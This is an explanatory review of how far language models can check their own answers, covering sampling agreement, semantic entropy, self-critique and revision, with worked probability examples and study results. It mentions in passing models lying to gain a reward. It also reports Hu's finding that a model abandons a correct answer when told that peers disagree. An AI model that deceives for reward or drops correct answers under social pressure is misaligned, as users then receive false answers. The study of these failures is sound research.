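# Limits of self-verification when a language model checks its own answers

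## What self-verification is and what a check must do

Self-verification is any check of a language model's answer by the model that produced it, with no outside source, tool or second model. The model can use the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, both to generate an answer and to judge it, so a developer only needs to write a second prompt. This makes self-verification an easy defence to add against hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models present as fact. Its effectiveness depends on which errors it catches and how many it misses.

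In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose a user sees only the first of these, 3 July. The user can test it by sampling again, and here that works, because three different dates are a good sign that the model is guessing. Agreement would prove less, because a model can be wrong every time. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though there is only one. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models got only a few questions wrong on an official law-school admission test, but they gave the same wrong answer to those questions in all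 five samples.

Another way is self-critique, in which the model is given the question and the answer "3 July" and asked whether the answer is correct, or what is wrong with it. The model could also answer separate questions about the draft, such as the season of Kalai's birth or Kalai's star sign. An answer of "autumn" would conflict with 3 July and cast doubt on it. Chain-of-verification (CoVe) uses this idea and has the model write the test questions itself. It can help only if the weights hold the right fact in some form that the direct question failed to bring out.

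All three methods use one model in two roles. As the generator it produces an answer, and as the verifier it accepts or rejects one. (When the check is resampling, "accept" can simply mean that the samples agree.) Two numbers describe a verifier: its true acceptance rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Measuring them requires a clear line between right and wrong, which is a reason to use "hallucination" only for false statements. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers text without outside support, so a true statement can count as a hallucination.

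### What one accepting verdict is worth

Let p be the probability that an answer is right before any check, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. Of all answers, a share p × t is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × f is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule then amounts to asking what part of the accepted pile is right:

P(right, given acceptance) = p × t ÷ [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

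The rule is easier to see in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (t ÷ f)

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives this formula for any verifier, human or machine, assuming that the verifier's errors are independent of the generator's once we know whether the answer is right. A single verdict doesn't require this assumption if t and f were measured for this verifier on this generator's answers. The assumption matters when someone uses rates measured on another generator, or multiplies by t ÷ f a second time because the verifier accepted twice.

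Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and the verifier accepts 665 of those. How useful the check is then depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers it rejects.

| False acceptance rate | Answers accepted, of 1,000 | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 755 | 88% | 14% |
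| 70% | 875 | 76% | 28% |
| 95% | 950 | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so t ÷ f equals 1 and the check leaves the odds unchanged. Adding a page of careful-sounding analysis to each verdict would not change this, because the formula does not include a verdict's tone. In the middle row, an acceptance raises the probability that the answer is right by only six percentage points, though a rejection is still strong evidence of an error. For accepted answers to be right 99% of the time, this verifier would have to cut its false acceptance rate to about 2%.

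The last row also shows why a verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide. That verifier judges 68% of answers correctly, while a rule that accepted everything would score 70%. The same thing happened in *CRITIC* (2023), where ChatGPT's verdicts on its own answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, did worse than a baseline that called every answer true.

Measured rates can be close to those in the middle row. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*) had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judge its own answers to factual questions immediately after giving them. Their published shares imply a true acceptance rate of about 93% and a false acceptance rate of about 68%. Overall, 46% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 54% of those it accepted.

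The smaller Qwen3-8B was worse at checking its answers when the prompt included the reasoning behind them. It then accepted 96% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones, so 25% of accepted answers were right, compared with 23% of all answers. When the prompt showed only the answer, it accepted 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and 34% of accepted answers were right. Tu and colleagues allowed only an immediate verdict, so a model that reasons before judging may do better.

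A strict verifier may also fail to tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on graph colouring, which means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two linked points share one. As verifier, GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Only 17% of the colourings it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of all the colourings. Thirty acceptances are too few to conclude that a colouring was less likely to be correct if GPT-4 accepted it, but they give no sign that it was more likely to be. GPT-4's verdicts were still correct 72% of the time, because most of the colourings were wrong and it rejected nearly everything.

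A model's t and f can also change with the problems and with the generator. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers recognise correct answers more often on easier problems, and that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. Rates measured on one model and set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rates on another.

### Why a self-check might work, and why it might not

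The hope for self-verification rests on the observation that checking an answer often looks easier than producing one. Solving a hard Sudoku takes search, but checking a finished grid takes only a pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists express the general idea in the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a correct solution is quick to check but no method can find one quickly in every case.

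*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) explicitly assumes that a language model finds it easier to verify a candidate answer than to generate the right one. Its argument is that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. This argument is weak because the conjecture concerns the running time of exact algorithms, and a model's agreement with it would not show how well the model checks a candidate answer. Stechly and colleagues object to applying complexity theory here at all, because if a model's output is closer to approximate retrieval than to computation, the complexity of the task should hardly matter to its performance.

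Kalai and colleagues show one sense in which judging a statement is easier than generating a valid one. They turn a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid statements, up to correction terms that are small in the cases of interest.

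But the same inequality also explains the birthday example. Nothing about a person predicts the date, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. If the date is missing from the training data, the classifier can do little better than chance, and the generator will nearly always be wrong if it answers at all. Rare facts are almost as hard. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The theorem covers a classifier that applies a threshold to the model's probabilities, so it does not settle what happens when a developer asks the model to judge an answer in words. It does show that checking can be easier than generating in general and still fail on the facts a model is most likely to make up.

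One argument against self-checks is that a model's feedback on its own answers relies on the same knowledge and parameters that produced them (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). If training has left a false association between Kalai and 3 July, the model uses it in answering and may use it again in checking the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) argue that verifying a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it, whereas a Sudoku grid contains most of the information needed to check it.

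When a model checks its own answer, it may not repeat an arithmetic slip from the first pass, because a different prompt leads to a different computation even with the same weights. But many recent models already look for such slips before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect that this is why a further check adds so little for the newer models. Their explanation is reasonable, though counting phrases doesn't establish that the earlier checks caught anything. The 70% accuracy in the worked example already reflects any checking the model did before answering, so a separate verifier has to find the errors that remain.

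### Flagging, choosing and revising

What a check must do also depends on what happens after the verdict.

The simplest use of self-verification is to flag answers in which the verifier has low confidence, so the system can withhold them or pass them to a person. Confidence then has to be comparable from one question to the next, and it has to beat signals that need no extra computation, such as the probability the model originally gave its answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared self-verification on five small models with a baseline, the answer's average log-probability per token (word fragment). It measured the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-verification raised this figure for Qwen-7B from 0.555 to 0.886.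 On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them often did better than the self-check on TruthfulQA, with no extra computation.

Choosing among several answers to one question is a different task, because the verifier only has to give the right answer the highest score. It can do this even if its scores are far too generous on every question. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested several such scores on mathematics problems with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They found that a score's usefulness depended on the method that used it, so a score that ranks candidates well may not serve other purposes. They also distinguish answers that a model could have got right from answers it could not, and choosing helps only with the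 first kind. If none of DeepSeek-V3's samples contains Kalai's real birthday, no ranking of them will produce it, though a flag could still warn the user.

A system can also choose an answer by sampling until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues call the benefit verifier gain and predict it with the Bayes formula. It is the probability that an accepted answer is right minus the generator's original accuracy. In the worked example, the gains are 18, 6 and 0 percentage points. Across their models and nine benchmarks, self-verification gave smaller gains than checking by other models.

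Revising requires the most, since the model must both doubt its old answer and produce a better one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these two abilities separately on school mathematics problems, using older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to check and fix them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%, so it probably fixed some by solving the problem again without first recognising the error.

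Li ran these tests only on wrong solutions, so they don't measure how often a model rejects correct solutions or spoils them in revision. GPT-3.5's 82% rejection rate would be worthless if it also rejected 82% of its correct work. Revision also applies to correct answers and will spoil some of them. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, solved 470 of 500 problems and repaired 5 of its 30 errors, a gain that would have been cancelled if it had spoiled 5 of the 470 correct answers.

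## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

Resampling is the simplest of the three self-checks because the model never has to judge an answer. Counting matching answers works much better for picking an answer than for deciding how far to trust one.

### Voting on a final answer

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time it is asked.

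Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this variation to raise accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.
2. Sample a number of these solutions (40 in the main experiments).
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that occurs most often.

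"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a problem about the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Among its sampled solutions, one subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached the right answer, 25. The method assumes that correct solutions, even when their steps differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

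On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given the solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. The number of matching answers contained information that the probability of a single solution did not. Voting did not help UL2, a much smaller model, join the last letters of a series of words, a task on which it scored 0% with or without voting.

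In the same experiments, the share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggested using that share to estimate the model's uncertainty, and much later work on detecting hallucinations relies on the same idea.

### Comparing longer texts

A vote needs answers that match exactly, and two biographies of the same person almost never do. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) instead check one sentence at a time. The model writes one passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence of the first passage, a language model reads each of the 20 others and answers whether that passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and an unusable reply as 0.5. The average is the sentence's score, and a score near 1 marks a likely hallucination.

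Manakul and colleagues tested this method, which they call SelfCheckGPT, on 238 Wikipedia-style articles written by GPT-3, most of them about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Each method's score is the area under a precision–recall curve, which is higher when the method ranks false sentences first. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, against 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. A random ranking would score 73.0, the percentage of false sentences, so 93.4 is a smaller improvement over chance than it looks. Picking out the true sentences was harder, and SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1, against 54.0 for token probabilities and 27.0 for a random ranking.

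In these tests a second model, ChatGPT, compared the texts, but GPT-3 did nearly as well when it compared its own passages. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores from 0.78 to 0.86. The article contained facts that GPT-3's samples lacked, and that even many more samples might not have supplied.

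### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how widely a model's answers scatter in meaning. Their method samples ten answers and sorts them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy:

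semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If a developer can't see the model's probabilities, using the share of samples in each group as P(c) works nearly as well.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France five times, and it answers "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital is Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and "Lyon". If we count each wording as a separate answer, each has a probability of 0.2 and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. Five different cities would give the same entropy. If we group the answers by meaning, there are two groups with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy drops to 0.50. It would be 0 if all five answers meant Paris. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would give an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible with three samples.

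Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had a 79% chance of scoring a right answer as more certain than a wrong one. The chance was 69% both for entropy over exact wordings and for asking the model whether its answer is true. But the grouping step can fail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The grouping step put these in different groups, so the answer was wrongly flagged.

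Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch only one kind of error, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Asked what the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. They exclude common misconceptions learned from training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. On these a model can be wrong in the same way every time, and they say plainly that their method does not help there. Their tests counted every wrong answer, including errors of the excluded kinds, so the 79% probably understates how well the method catches arbitrary ones. (The word is a trap for readers of this literature, since *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation"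 for the opposite, an error that recurs however the question is phrased.)

### What agreement estimates

For a fixed question, prompt and temperature, a model has some probability q of giving a particular answer. Each sample is an independent draw, so the share of n samples that give that answer estimates q with a standard error of √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n). If q is 0.8, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with 10 samples and 6 with 50. Taking more samples identifies the model's most frequent answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is true.

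Whether a vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If four wrong answers split the other 60% equally, the right one leads each by 25 percentage points, and a vote of 50 samples will nearly always select it. If a single wrong answer makes up the whole 60%, voting lowers accuracy from 40% with one sample to about 25% with 11 and about 7% with 51.

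*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on most of the hard science problems tested. Even where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% of the time for a Llama model. The Llama model did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

### How often agreement is wrong

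Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, sampling each question 50 times at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Participants shared some questions but wrote their own prompts, so Ding could check whether an error recurred when someone else asked the same question.

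Ding then computed the rank correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right. A value of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. All twelve correlations were positive, and they were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). One likely reason is that each GPQA question has only three wrong options, so wrong answers coincide more easily than they do on AIME, where answers are integers.

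The GPQA results illustrate this for someone who trusts an answer whenever at least 80% of the samples agree. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Answers with at least 80% agreement | All answers that are right | Right when agreement is at least 80% | Right when agreement is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% | 32% |
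| GPT-4.1 mini, with chain of thought | 59% | 58% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 35% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. A verifier that accepted answers at this level of agreement would accept about 83% of the right answers and about 71% of the wrong ones, so acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right by only four percentage points. GPT-4.1 was the largest of the three models and slightly less accurate here than mini, but its samples agreed with each other more often. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

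Many of the confident errors also persisted when the prompt changed. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner. On two questions whose correct answer was B, several of the models answered C for every runner. A few of these cases may be due to faults in the answer key, since Ding found some questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options rather than their content. Ding sampled each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times in the original order of options and in two shuffled orders. A model choosing by content should have picked the same answer even when its letter changed. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in all orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, about 15% of the time instead of 25%, whatever its text. Mini's accuracy fell from 50%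 to 29% under shuffling, although with so few questions the margins of error overlap. Resampling with the options in a fixed order can't expose this problem, because every sample has the same bias towards certain letters.

An exploratory check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7, the top tier, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the middle tier, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its agreement predicted correctness better (a correlation of 0.74, against 0.44 for Opus). High agreement is therefore better evidence of correctness for some models than for others, and a higher-tier model's agreement is not always more reliable.

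The Claude models also shared errors with GPT-4.1. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their general preferences for certain options. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, the figures were 67% and 31%. Opus showed the same tendency on 12 questions, too few for a firm result. A panel of models from different companies can therefore agree because the models share a mistake.

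The audit's GPT-4.1 models are old by the standards of late 2026, its runners may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (89% against 82% on average) at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was a worse guide to correctness. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) later reanalysed the released data and found agreement slightly more informative. A right answer had a 61–85% chance of showing more agreement than a wrong one, so agreement is a real but noisy signal of correctness.

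### Models that reason before answering

Ding did not test models trained to reason at length before they answer, as leading models now do. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests that such reasoning makes agreement less trustworthy, though one might expect the opposite because reasoning gives the model a chance to remove careless mistakes. The paper compares each model with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same. The main comparison covers two model sizes, five benchmarks and 74,944 samples.

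Reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. A plausible explanation is that reasoning removes many of the slips that produce varied wrong answers, so the errors that remain come from a misreading or a false premise that produces the same wrong answer each time. Sampling eight answers instead of one also appeared to help the models three times as much without reasoning as with it.

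Another signal, the probability of the answer, reversed direction in a model with eight billion parameters. A higher probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. A confidence threshold tuned on one setting could therefore do harm in the other.

The size of these effects in the largest commercial models is still unknown. One hint is that the leading models repeated their few errors in every sample on the law-school admission test described earlier. As models get better, their remaining errors may be the ones that measuring agreement is least likely to catch.

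### Errors that survive resampling

The simplest case is a wrong answer that never varies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Semantic entropy is 0 in these cases, the same as for a correct answer that the model gives every time. The paper's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. This could expose a guess that the model habitually repeats, but would probably not expose a falsehood that appears consistently in the training data.

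*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Tan and colleagues, who found that a detector can do worse than chance on errors that a model repeats from sample to sample. These errors vary even less than correct answers do, so a score based on agreement will often rank the errors as more trustworthy.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes instead of the random seed. They gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions and varied the order of the options, the order of the worked examples, or the wording. Individual answers changed even when overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, under every prompt, but its answer to about 60% of the questions changed with the prompt.

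One test question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B gave different wrong answers depending on the order of the options. Its instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A user who repeated the question with the options rearranged would have noticed that Llama3-8B was unreliable, but the tuned model's consistent wrong answer would have reassured them.

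Ganesh and colleagues then tested what hallucination detectors pick up, using four scores, including one adapted from SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, the average score differed significantly between answers that were stable across prompts and answers that were not. It differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six, and in none of the four on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions produce stable errors. The SelfCheckGPT adaptation was an exception on one benchmark, where the difference was significant between right and wrong answers but narrowly missed significance between stable and unstable ones. Overall, the scores clearly tracked stability more often than correctness. Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that detectors detect consistency and not correctness is still a little strong, because the scores did differ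 by correctness in half the combinations, and because they compared averages across models, which can hide how well a score sorts individual answers.

A model can make a stable error about a fact it has learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put the same questions in a harmless setting, such as a message from a child needing help with a school project. The models got some of these questions wrong, and 10–40% of the errors lay above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether the researchers measured certainty by token probabilities or by semantic entropy.

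The same questions tended to produce these errors in a second, quite different setting, so the errors were not random noise. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low, and the one based on sampling let through more of the hallucinations than the two based on probability or entropy. All the models were fairly small (7 to 27 billion parameters), and the prompts were chosen because they caused errors, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

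*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the right answer stored and whether it gives the wrong one with high certainty. To test the first distinction, the team altered the model's internal activations to push it towards factual answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on facts that seemed to be stored and less than 8% of the others, as expected if the model did store those facts. Sampling the same prompt again is a poor way to correct confident errors on stored facts. Asking the question alone, without the child or the school project, would often produce the right answer.

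Misleading context can also change a right answer that every sample agreed on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents who all favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model's answers to questions about related facts helped to predict which of its original answers would hold. In a milder test, accuracy fell by 17.6% where the model knew the related facts best and by 28.8% where it knew them worst. This method isn't a self-check, because it needs an answer key for the related facts. But the results suggest that a model's answers to other questions contain information that repeated samples of one answer do not.

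### What agreement is good for

Voting is still a sound way to raise accuracy when a question has a short final answer and the model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples bring most of the gain. A developer can check whether the wrong answers vary by running the vote on questions with known answers. This test will also show whether voting lowers the model's accuracy, as it does for some models.

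Agreement can also show when to stop sampling. If the first several answers match, further samples will rarely change the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. In a simulation on the audit data, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. This rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making more errors. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) evaluates a similar rule for AI agents' decisions but warns that agreement is not a reliable sign of confidence.

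Disagreement between samples is more useful than agreement for flagging doubtful answers, since agreement shows only that an answer is stable. In the GPQA results above, every model was right only 30–38% of the time when agreement was below 80%, so a system has good reason to withhold those answers or look them up. It can flag more of the unstable answers by rewording the question and shuffling any options between samples.

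Flagged questions also need to go to a model that can answer them more accurately. Ding simulated a system that answered GPQA questions with a cheap model and sent those with low agreement to a more expensive one. At best, the system got 36% right, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone. It sent its hardest questions to GPT-4.1, which was more consistent than mini but no more accurate.

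## Asking the model to judge or revise its own answer

Self-critique might expose an error that the model repeats in every sample, which resampling can't do, because the model sees a finished answer and gets a new question about it. The model can then judge the answer, revise it or choose among several candidates. Judging helps on some tasks, but revision has worked less well, mainly because models also change correct answers.

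### Asking for a verdict

When the prompt asks whether an answer is true or false, a developer can read the verdict from the model's probabilities instead of its text. If the model gives the reply "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" a probability of 0.2, then:

P(True) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

Researchers at Anthropic tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted: about 80% of the answers they gave a probability of 0.8 were right. P(True) also gave encouraging results on open-ended questions, and it improved when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one of them. A plausible reason is that seeing different answers can raise doubts about the one being judged.

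Phalod compared a self-check, P(True), with simpler confidence scores and found that it did well on ARC-Challenge but poorly on TruthfulQA. Phalod also measured how much a system would gain by withholding its least confident answers. If Qwen-7B answered only the half of the ARC questions on which it was most confident, it got 12% of them wrong when confidence was measured by P(True) and 36% when it was measured by average log-probability. With errors limited to 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using P(True) and 1% using average log-probability.

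The summed log-probability, which needs no second prompt, came close to the self-check on ARC, with 15% errors on the most confident half. On TruthfulQA it did better than the self-check (26% errors against 35%). The comparison isn't exact, because the summed score was used both to choose the answers and to rate confidence in them, while the self-check rated answers chosen by the average score. Still, a developer who can see the model's probabilities should try the summed log-probability first.

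The wording of the prompt can also affect how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a smaller Qwen model scored a right answer above a wrong one 62% of the time when asked to audit the answer and 55% of the time when asked only whether the answer was correct. On ARC, the two prompts gave almost the same results.

### How revision can lower accuracy

Many self-critique systems also prompt the model for a better answer. *Self-Refine* (2023) does this with one model and three prompts. The first prompt produces an answer, the second produces feedback on it, and the third produces a new version that uses the feedback. The last two steps repeat until the output meets a stopping condition.

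The examples in *Self-Refine* include making a chatbot's reply more engaging and making a piece of code run faster. First drafts of this kind nearly always leave room for improvement. But if a question has one right answer and the model has already given it, revision can't improve the answer and may make it wrong.

Suppose a round of revision breaks a share b of the right answers and fixes a share r of the wrong ones. If p is the accuracy before the round, then:

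accuracy after = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, with a loop that breaks 10% of right answers and fixes 20% of wrong ones.

| Right before revision | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 120 | 480 |
| 700 | 70 | 60 | 690 |
| 900 | 90 | 20 | 830 |

This loop is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, but it lowers the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time, because that model has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same when p, the model's initial accuracy, equals r ÷ (r + b), where r is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and b is the chance of breaking a right one. Here, that value is 67%. If the two rates stayed the same, further rounds would move accuracy towards 67%, whether it started above or below.

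Revision makes a right answer wrong only if the verifier rejects it and the replacement is wrong. A verifier that accepted every right answer would therefore reduce b to zero, and revision could not lower accuracy.

Keeping good revisions and undoing bad ones with a filter doesn't avoid the problem, as Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake*. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so identifying harmful revisions requires knowing whether the original answer was right. Hu tested this on multiple-choice questions by telling models that several peers had chosen a different answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse when told that three peers had chosen it.

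Across six model families, the best available signal had a 64–89% chance of ranking a right first answer above a wrong one. A filter strict enough to catch about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the models' explanations for changing their answers did no better than chance. These models were responding to peers, not to their own critique, so the percentages may not hold for self-critique, but the logical point applies to any revision. An experiment described below shows that an imperfect filter can still be worth having.

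### The early dispute

Early work on self-correction reported large improvements in reasoning. Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The loop ended as soon as the model got a question right, so it could correct its mistakes but had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

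Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the labels. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for at most two rounds. With the labels, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Random guessing could have produced most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess, without repeating an option, would have reached about 88% in two rounds.

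Without the labels, the gains disappeared. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K and only 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards another option. They also tried three versions of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, especially for Llama-2, but no version improved it.

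They raised two further objections that still apply to newer work. One is that a method that calls the model several times should be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K, they scored 83.0% with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

The other objection is that gains from revision may come from instructions missing from the first prompt. On a constrained-writing task from *Self-Refine*, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

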